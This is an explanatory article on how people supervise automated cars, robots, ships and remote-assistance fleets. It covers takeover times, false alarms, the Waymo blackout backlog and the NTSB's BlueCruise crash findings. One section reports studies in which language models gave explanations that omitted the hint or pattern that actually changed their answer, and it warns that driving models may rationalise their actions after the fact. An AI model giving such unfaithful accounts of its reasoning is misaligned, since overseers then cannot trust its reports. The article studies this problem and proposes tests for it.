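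However, participants could not check it, and the two exits were equally far away. The robot's most effective message therefore gave them no good reason to choose the robot's exit over the crowd's. A longer version, which described the emergency and how the robot had learned about the exits, persuaded no more people and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

Robots can also win back some trust without explaining their failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks or counted them. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, played an apology and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in their ratings of how the robot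 communicated, while their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. A worker can't tell from such an apology whether the next count will be right.

The broadest evidence comes from software that helps people make decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). In each experiment, people sorted cases into categories, such as deciding whether a comment was abusive. People with AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations (7,706 participants). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is ten percentage points, adding explanations raises accuracy by about 0.9 points.

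Even that gain may be overstated. Haag graded each study for flaws such as unclear random assignment. The gain was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those at low risk. Explanations that listed the most important factors, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer did not differ significantly in their effect.

These results rule out a large average benefit in such tasks, but they do not show whether explanations inform or persuade, because persuasion can also raise accuracy. When people choose between two options with advice that is usually right, an explanation that only persuades can raise their accuracy by making them accept more of all the advice, good and bad, while one that informs helps them reject the bad advice.

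| Invented case | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions if 80% of advice is correct | Right decisions if 40% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| Explanation that persuades | 90% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Explanation that informs | 85% | 80% | 84% | 82% |

In an experiment where most of the advice is correct, both explanations would seem to work. The persuasive one causes harm when the machine is outside its limits and most of its advice is wrong. Researchers therefore need to report separately how people respond to correct and wrong advice, as Mercado and colleagues did for uncrewed vehicles.

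Mercado's participants could check the software against outside information, which many people in Haag's studies probably lacked. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI system unless they make its answer easier to verify. On this view, "Object in lane" is a useful explanation because a driver can look at the lane, but "I know the closest exit" is a poor one for somebody in a smoke-filled corridor, who can't easily check it.

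Haag's analysis covers only the accuracy of classifications, so its figures may not apply to cars and robots. It also leaves out other effects that might justify an explanation. In Verhagen's experiments on morally sensitive decisions, for example, people took more responsibility for the outcome when the machine explained the possible consequences.

### Whether the stated reason is the real cause

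A driver who checks the lane can see whether there is an object in it, but not whether the car braked because of it. Suppose a car's radar mistakes a metal bridge for an obstacle and the car brakes just as a cyclist is riding along the pavement. A language model given the camera image and the fact that the car is braking might well output "Slowing for cyclist". The driver sees the cyclist, accepts the explanation and concludes that the car is cautious around cyclists, which may be false, without learning that it brakes for bridges.

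An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that produced the action. In 2018 Jinkyu Kim and colleagues distinguished explanations that draw on a car's internal workings from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. Kaufman and colleagues modelled their driving explanations on Kim's. A simple emergency brake can easily give a faithful explanation by reporting the measurement that crossed its threshold. A large neural network has no such single measurement to report, and a fluent sentence from a language model can hide that.

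Experiments show that a language model can write out detailed reasoning that leaves out what changed its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations justified the choice on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those models are no longer current and were answering questions, not driving, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular car.

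Some newer driving systems use the same model to explain and plan their driving. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which the company's researchers presented in October 2025, writes a short causal explanation and plans a path, and part of its training rewards agreement between the two. This should make contradictions rarer, such as announcing a merge while slowing down. But an explanation can match the action and still give the wrong reason, as when a car displays "Slowing for cyclist" while braking for a bridge.

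Engineers can test faithfulness by changing the supposed cause and running the software again. Suppose they take 200 recorded braking events in which the explanation names a road user, erase that road user from the sensor data, and find that the car still brakes in 60 of them. In those 60, the named road user was not necessary for the braking. Some of these explanations may still be partly right, since there can be two good reasons to brake, and poorly edited sensor data can itself make the software brake. But a rate of 30% would be a strong reason not to treat the explanations as a record of the car's decisions.

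An operator cannot run this test while driving, but can treat a generated reason as a claim about the scene, check it when there is time, and avoid using it to predict what the machine will do elsewhere. Designers could help by marking the detected object on the display, using data taken directly from the software that controls the brakes. In the bridge example, the display would outline the bridge while the message named the cyclist, and the driver could see the mismatch.

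Bystanders can test explanations of failures more easily than explanations of actions. If a robot reports that it failed because the milk was too far away, someone can take a few seconds to move the carton closer and let the robot try again. If it still fails, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

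## When the machine asks a human to take over or help

When a machine reaches a limit it cannot get past alone, it needs the operator to take over the task or answer a question. A Level 3 car issues a takeover request, while a driverless taxi contacts a remote assistant. Either way, a person who was doing something else has to work out quickly what is going on.

### From the alert to steady driving

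Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 30 metres a second while the person in the driver's seat watches a film on the dashboard screen. The car receives a report of roadworks 450 metres ahead, where the lane lines disappear. The takeover might go as follows. The times are invented, but the first action comes at about the average time in experiments.

| Step | What happens | Seconds after the request |
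|---|---|---|
| The car detects a limit | Its software classifies the roadworks as outside its design domain | Just before 0 |
| The car warns | A chime sounds, a message appears and the film stops | 0 |
| The driver looks | The driver's eyes move from the screen to the road | 0.8 |
| The driver acts | The driver grips the wheel and brakes | 2.7 |
| The driver understands | The driver realises that the left lane is closing and that a van is alongside | 5 |
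| The driver regains stable control | The car holds a steady speed and position in the correct lane | 12 |

A driver who is asked to take over acts before understanding the scene, because gripping the wheel takes less time than working out where the traffic is going. Ideally, the driver would understand the scene first.

Most researchers measure takeover time, which runs from the request (or from the hazard, if there is no request) to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

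Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| A request with sound, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds |

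The last figure comes from five studies at most. The effect of available time shows that a slower takeover is not necessarily worse, because drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position.

Drivers on real roads may be slower than these averages suggest. Only five of the studies used a real car. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through more than one condition, which meant many had practised. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, so Zhang, de Winter and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe to give drivers.

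Regulators have still had to decide how long a car should wait for the driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour. After a takeover request, the car must keep driving and must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop, but it may not begin stopping until at least ten seconds after the request. It should then aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. In the example, the car would travel 300 metres in the ten seconds and about 112 metres while braking, and stop just before the roadworks.

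The driver may have less than ten seconds before the car reaches the hazard. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For unexpected roadworks or bad weather, the regulation only requires the car to make the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. The regulation also requires the car to handle sudden obstacles itself, so a Level 3 car that detects a mattress in the road must brake without waiting for the driver.

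Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, but some drivers in a large fleet will respond very slowly. If one takeover in 1,000 took longer than ten seconds and the fleet's cars made 50,000 requests a day, 50 cars a day would begin to stop on motorways, some in a traffic lane.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time does not measure what the driver knew. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into a van scores better on this measure than one who checks the mirror and brakes after three seconds.

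*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may not be the cause, because urgent situations make people respond quickly and are also more dangerous however people respond. Even so, a designer cannot treat a shorter takeover time as an improvement without also checking what the driver did next.

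The two reviews differ on how traffic affects takeover time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found slower takeovers when drivers had to take other vehicles into account. The later review found faster takeovers in heavier traffic and suggests this was because drivers were more alert. Both effects could be real, since traffic gives a driver more to look at and more reason to pay attention.

Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, lists the factors that significantly affect takeover time: the time available, practice, failures without warning, and handheld tasks. It lists more factors for how well people drive afterwards, including trust, fatigue and alcohol. A tired driver may therefore take the wheel as promptly as a rested one but then drive worse.

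Under the UN regulation, if a driver responds to a request only by taking hold of the wheel, the car may switch off its automation only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. A camera can confirm that the driver is looking towards the van, but not that they have realised it is about to change lanes. More time would help them realise this, as would a request that identifies the problem. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that alerts indicating the direction of the hazard did not shorten takeover times, but note that such alerts might still improve what drivers do.

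### Why most alerts can be false

A request is useful only if the operator takes it seriously, and even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a car checks once a minute for conditions it cannot handle, and such a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the checks without one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

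P(hazard | alert) = P(alert | hazard) × P(hazard) ÷ P(alert)

An alert can occur with a hazard or without one, so P(alert) is the sum of the two cases:

P(alert) = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01098

P(hazard | alert) = 0.00099 ÷ 0.01098 ≈ 0.09

Only about 9% of alerts are real. In 100,000 checks there are 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them but also raises 999 false alarms. The driver gets an alert about every hour and a half, and a real one about every 17 hours.

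A driver who dismisses every alert will be right ten times out of eleven. Ignoring them all is still a poor policy if missing a hazard is more than about 11 times as bad as responding unnecessarily, which it usually is on a motorway. But people learn from what usually happens. In Tijerina and colleagues' experiment, for example, unnecessary notices seemed to teach some drivers to respond late.

Alerts from the same detector are far more likely to be real where hazards are common. An alert multiplies the odds of a hazard by 99 (0.99 ÷ 0.01). On an ordinary day, that raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:10, so about 9% of alerts would be real. In thick fog, where perhaps one check in 20 finds a hazard, 84% would be real. A designer could therefore make the detector more sensitive in fog and less sensitive on a clear day.

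Designers can also raise the threshold for an alert, which reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards. The table is based on a hypothetical detector whose scores follow two slightly overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for hazards and one for safe conditions. The share of alerts that drivers act on is an invented figure that rises as alerts become more reliable.

| False-alarm rate | Hazards detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Alerts that drivers act on | Hazards handled |
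|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9 | 4,995 | 2% | 30% | 30 |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 60% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% | 90% | 85 |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% | 98% | 81 |

The most sensitive setting detects nearly everything but has the worst result, because drivers ignore most of its alerts. With the strictest setting, drivers believe the alerts, but the system misses 18 hazards. On these figures, the best setting is in between. Where it falls depends on how quickly people lose patience, which a test of the detector alone cannot measure.

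The best threshold also depends on what the driver is doing. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road may notice a hazard that the detector missed, but a Level 3 driver may be watching a film and miss it too. Even a correct alert can arrive too late to use, as some did in the crashes involving Tesla's FSD.

### Advice from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its request goes to a person elsewhere. That person might only give advice, as Waymo's remote assistants do, or might steer and brake the car over a data link.

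Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 15 metres a second travels 4.5 metres in that time, so the remote driver is steering by an old image. With remote assistance, the car can keep braking and steering itself during the delay, though the advice may be out of date when it arrives.

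Some companies allow a little of both. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour), starting from a standstill. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, permits only advice. If no assistant answers, the trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the motorway.

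According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones might send a human assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's cameras, rewind it, and compare it with a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can then answer the question, request a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, suggest a path by drawing it. In a video Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

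According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey (2026), an assistant typically answers in seconds, then returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car. The cars may request confirmation even when the software could proceed confidently, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. None of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often its cars request help.

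An assistant can also get the answer wrong. According to the US transport safety board (NTSB), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked an assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The assistant was in Michigan, so the overseas staffing that Markey criticises did not cause this error.

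The companies' assurance that their software rejects dangerous advice may be more convincing for a proposed path than for an answer to a question. A car can use its own sensors to check a path for cyclists, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because its software was uncertain.

### One assistant and many vehicles

Remote assistance saves labour because most cars need no help most of the time. Suppose one assistant serves 40 vehicles, each of which asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes a minute. The assistant is then busy for

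40 × 1 minute = 40 minutes in every hour, or 67% of the time.

If the requests come at random, some will overlap, and a car will wait a little under a minute on average before the assistant turns to it.

Suppose the rate triples, so that each moving car requests help three times an hour. The full fleet would need 120 minutes of help every hour, twice what one person can give. A queue forms, but waiting cars make no new requests, so it stops growing at about 20 cars. The other 20 then make 60 requests an hour, which is as many as the assistant can answer. Half the fleet is stationary at any moment, and each request stops a car for about 20 minutes.

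A large shared pool of assistants handles random variation in requests better than small separate pools do. If 70 people serve 3,000 cars and the cars need help independently of one another, a busy minute in one district usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere. Sharing helps much less when a single cause affects hundreds of cars at once, and a company that plans its staffing from the average number of requests will not have planned for such an event.

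### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went out. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to congestion on already jammed streets.

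The delays grew during the day. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the cars got through the early stages without much trouble, but that requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening. The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. Local News Matters puts it at more than 1,500, but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company gave no count at a regulator's conference in January. Waymo did acknowledge a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

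As in the load example, one event in Waymo's account made many cars request help at the same time. The example cannot reproduce the actual queue, because Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or exactly how long the answers take. But the published figures suggest that the total number of requests was not the whole problem. If Waymo had 70 assistants on duty, as it did two months later, and each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, the assistants could have handled them all in 100 minutes. The backlog probably depended more on how many requests came at once, how long each answer took, and how many assistants with the right training were free.

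The overload also affected people trying to move the stopped cars, which may block a fire engine even if their passengers are safe. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a dispatcher for the city's emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

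Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. On this view, each car worked as designed, but the company had not prepared for so many cars doing the same thing at once. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who helps cars one at a time, in the order they asked, may tell a car to proceed when it has nowhere to go. Clearing the jam could require someone to see the whole street and choose which car moves first.

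Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It has since changed the software so that it can inform cars of a regional outage. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain explains that cars at dark traffic lights then do not need to contact an assistant.

This is another change of threshold. With fewer requests, the cars that really need help get it sooner, but more cars enter dark junctions without a human check. The trade is good if most of the checks were unnecessary, and Waymo's statement that its cars resolve most requests alone suggests they were. To judge the trade, an outsider would need to know how often an assistant's answer had stopped a car from making a mistake.

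### Ships and ground robots

A person on shore who takes over a ship has only the information its sensors transmit, whereas the driver of a Level 3 car who receives a takeover request can also look through the windscreen. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and finds that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

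A person on shore can supervise a ship as a backup operator or a passive operator. A backup operator follows the incoming information and decides when to step in, while a passive operator stays on standby until the ship asks for help. The passive operator can look after more ships, but knows less at the start of each takeover and depends entirely on the ship to detect when it has reached its limits.

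Ships usually give people more time than cars do. If two vessels are 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 24 knots, they will meet in ten minutes. But the operator may need those minutes to work out which of several ships is the danger, how the wind and current are affecting the vessel, and which collision rule applies. A large ship also takes a long time to turn or stop, so the operator may have to act well before the ten minutes are up. If the operator's understanding of the situation differs from the information the ship is using, the operator comes under more stress and makes worse decisions.

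Designers have proposed several substitutes for being on board, such as immersive displays and small drones that fly ahead of the ship. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares propose a display that estimates how busy the operator is and adjusts when and how much it explains. This might spare an overloaded operator a long explanation during a handover, but if the estimate is wrong, the display could hide something important.

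Ground robots add the problem of judging terrain. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that people guide remotely across rough ground, points out that operator and robot can reach different conclusions about the same slope. The robot senses the ground on the spot, while the operator has a delayed and incomplete picture but may know more about that kind of ground. An operator might refuse to cross a dark patch seen on the video, although the robot has measured firm soil. Or the robot might warn of an obstacle that an experienced operator recognises as tall grass. Novices tend to be more cautious and to depend more on explicit feedback, so two operators may decide differently about the same patch.

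The survey proposes measuring this disagreement, so that the robot can explain its judgement or change who is in control before a conflict occurs. One measure compares how much risk each side will accept:

alignment = 1 − |*τ*ₕ − *τ*ᵣ| ÷ Δ*τ*, or 0 if the result is negative.

Here *τ*ₕ and *τ*ᵣ are the risks at which the human and the robot refuse to go on, and Δ*τ* is the range used for scaling. Suppose the operator refuses at a 5% risk of getting stuck and the robot refuses at 20%. If the range is 50 percentage points, the alignment is 0.7. The robot could then ask before crossing anything it rates between 5% and 20%, and cross safer ground without asking.

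An operator and a robot can be highly aligned and both be wrong. If snow hides a ditch from the robot's sensors and from the video, both may judge the ground safe. Feng and colleagues therefore measure the team's performance as well as its agreement. Their measures are preliminary. For a robot on rough ground, the most direct check is to record how often it gets stuck on routes that both it and the operator had accepted.

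## When operators know the limits and still stop watching

A Level 2 car may reach a limit without asking its driver to take over. In early 2024, two drivers who were not watching the road hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes both crashes partly to overreliance and finds that the drivers' lack of familiarity with what BlueCruise could do was not a factor. If so, better information about the system's limits might not have prevented either crash.

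### The BlueCruise crashes

Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both crashes happened at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a broken-down Toyota |
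| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota |
| What the Ford's driver was doing | Looking at the navigation screen | Probably using a phone, after drinking |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road the rest of the time, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car's driver monitoring system tracked the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column, but it issued an alert only after five unbroken seconds of looking away. Even a 0.2-second glance at the road reset its timer, so it classified the driver as attentive throughout.

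The system detected two longer looks away and chimed 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second chime, the car was about 267 metres from the Honda, which was in view from about 400 metres on a straight, lit road. The driver needed about 130 metres to stop, allowing a second and a half to react before braking hard, so the chime came early enough. But the driver went back to the screen, and told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

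In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded that the driver's eyes were on the road for the last five seconds before the crash, but a picture from its camera shows the driver holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later had another person look at a phone in the same position in the same model of car, and the system classified the gaze as on the windscreen every time. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired, so the crash is poor evidence of how a sober driver who knew the system's limits would behave.

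The Philadelphia car also recorded what its radar and camera software had detected. Two seconds before impact, the software was tracking a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the Hyundai. It then registered no vehicle ahead for about a second, and detected the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away. Automatic emergency braking required a confidence level of 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, but the level stayed at 0 until impact. The software requested a collision warning only in the final 0.2 seconds, and investigators do not know whether the driver received it. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash.

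Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it did not respond to stationary vehicles, even ones it had detected. Better detection alone would therefore not have made it slow down. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for no reason. Emergency braking could still act above 65 mph, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake in such conditions.

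### What the drivers could have known

The NTSB applies its conclusion about familiarity to all its earlier investigations of partial automation. In one, the driver was playing a game on a phone. In another, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB considers learning a system's limits from a manual or a dealer only a first step. Drivers then find that the system copes well with, say, a straight road in light traffic, and they stop watching there, which is an example of the automation conundrum in individual drivers.

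The evidence that the driver was familiar with the car is much stronger for San Antonio than for Philadelphia. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand BlueCruise when speaking to Ford afterwards. Investigators could not establish how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with the car, which was registered to someone with the same surname. They inferred overreliance partly because the driver seemed to be holding the phone in a way meant to avoid alerts. The NTSB's formal findings rule out inexperience with the car only for San Antonio.

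A driver who is "familiar" with BlueCruise may know that it needs constant supervision without knowing which hazards it does not respond to. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road, and warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and that the car had trouble detecting vehicles without tail lights at night. It did not say that the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, so a driver who had read the whole manual could still have expected it to.

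At the hearing on the crashes, the NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, complained that carmakers disclose their systems' difficulty with stationary objects only in the owner's manual. According to Carrier Management, he added that many people do not read the whole manual and that its caveats do not match the advertising. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. Graham's complaint understated the problem at Ford, whose manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

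Ford had evidence before BlueCruise's release that new users misunderstood this kind of system. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019. In a 2019 road test of the system Ford was developing, 60% of drivers wrongly believed that it would steer the car back if the car left its lane. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings. Ford replied that it had since improved the display and messages, and that nearly everyone in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after a single drive.

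These tests concerned steering rather than stationary vehicles, so they do not contradict the NTSB's account of San Antonio. But they make it more likely that misunderstanding plays some part in overreliance generally. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness*, which introduces a collection of research on driver monitoring, names incorrect mental models and overreliance as common problems with Level 2 systems.

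Information has to reach someone who can use it. The 737 MAX and Patriot crews were watching their machines but lacked facts that could have changed what they did, whereas the San Antonio driver was reading a navigation screen.

### Drivers who look at a hazard and do not act

The San Antonio driver would probably have braked if the car had kept the driver's eyes on the road, but a Swedish study shows that this is not certain. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the drivers had to act to avoid.

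Reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Some drivers were also told explicitly about the system's limits and their responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object they were looking at. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers had expected the car to deal with it. In their view, paying attention includes understanding the need to act, as well as looking in the right direction.

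With 76 drivers, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. People on a test track may also assume that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous, and driving over a rubbish bag is not always a mistake. But these drivers had seen the automation work for only half an hour, while the San Antonio driver had owned the car for thousands of miles. Instructions and reminders were not enough for everyone, though they may still have helped, since most of the drivers avoided the object.

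Expectations also affect whether people notice a hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people could usually detect it in less than half a second. In a study where only 1% of the clips contained one, people missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. Stopped cars in the middle of a motorway are much rarer than that, and reading about them in a manual does not make a driver expect one on a particular drive.

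### Owners who treat their cars as self-driving

Many owners say they do not supervise partial automation as they should. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Owners of three makes said whether they were comfortable treating their system as self-driving. The figure was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. (The NTSB gives the highest figure as 52%.)

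These answers are self-reported, and Cadillac, Tesla and Nissan buyers differ, so the system's design may explain only part of the gap. But the behaviour owners reported fits their answers. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), regular users said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

Warnings and penalties had not stopped this. Autopilot and Super Cruise can both lock out drivers who ignore alerts. In a survey of 600 people described in Fierce Sensors' *Many US drivers treat their partially automated cars as fully self-driving*, 40% of the users of these two systems said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not come back on. Most owners still found such safeguards helpful, although some tried to get around them.

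David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, saw the survey as evidence that early adopters still understood the technology's limits poorly. But some owners may know the system can fail and consider the risk too small to worry about. Suppose, for example, that a car encounters a stopped vehicle it will not brake for once in 1,000 hours of hands-free driving, and that it crashes if the driver looks away during one particular five-second period. Those 1,000 hours contain 720,000 five-second periods, so a single five-second look away has a 1 in 720,000 chance of ending in a crash.

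A driver who looks away 20 times an hour for 300 hours a year does so 6,000 times, with a yearly crash risk of about 0.8%. Among 100,000 such drivers, there would be about 830 crashes a year, but almost all of the drivers would get through the year without one. Each time a driver checks a message and nothing happens, looking away will seem to have been safe, even if the driver knows the system's limits.

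Operators sometimes stop paying attention without choosing to. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that people's minds wander when they supervise monotonous driving. A fuller list of limits does nothing to stop this, and may make it easier to blame drivers for failing at a task that people do badly.

### Monitoring drivers and restricting the car

Because directives and warnings have limited effect, the NTSB thinks it is better to design systems that keep drivers engaged. It made six new non-binding recommendations in letters dated 14 April (NTSB, 2026).

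- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines on partial automation, covering driver engagement, misuse, maximum speeds and the use of other safety systems at the same time.
- NHTSA should require better driver monitoring, crash recordings that include data on partial automation, and automatic notification of the manufacturer after a crash (three recommendations).
- Ford should improve its driver monitoring in new vehicles. It should also change BlueCruise so that emergency braking is always on and the speed control does more to prevent speeding (two recommendations).

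None of the six recommendations is for Ford to tell drivers about the 65 mph cut-off. The ones on data address a different gap, in what manufacturers know about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. A manufacturer that misses crashes has less evidence to use when it describes its system's limits.

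The main alternatives to telling drivers more are driver monitoring, shared steering, geofencing and speed caps.

| Measure | Evidence in its favour | Role in the BlueCruise crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Reminders keep eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | Missed short glances at the screen and a phone held in front of the driver |
| Shared steering | Drivers stay more engaged, at least with their hands on the wheel | Available, but neither driver was using it as intended |
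| Geofencing (permitting use only on approved roads) | Prevents use elsewhere without relying on the driver | Both crashes happened on approved roads |
| Speed caps | Calculations show much less severe impacts | Both cars were above the speed at which cruise control responds to stationary vehicles |

Driver monitoring has the most direct support, though its value depends on the details. Ford's system could not meet the requirements that Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, now sets for its top ratings.

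| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Detecting the phone would have closed the gap that the Philadelphia driver seems to have used. In San Antonio, none of the driver's last three glances at the road would have reset Euro NCAP's count, and the three-second rule would have triggered the last alert at least two seconds earlier. Whether this would have prevented the crash is less clear, because the driver had already ignored the meaning of an alert that came in time. Victor's experiment also points to a weakness in camera monitoring, which can detect that a driver is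 looking at a stopped car but not whether the driver intends to brake for it.

**Shared steering** lets the driver make small corrections without switching the system off. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver steers within the lane, while the Super Cruise and Autopilot systems in the study stopped keeping the car centred. Research cited by the NTSB found that shared steering makes lane-keeping less precise but improves engagement. Drivers can feel the imprecision, so they are less inclined to leave the driving to the car.

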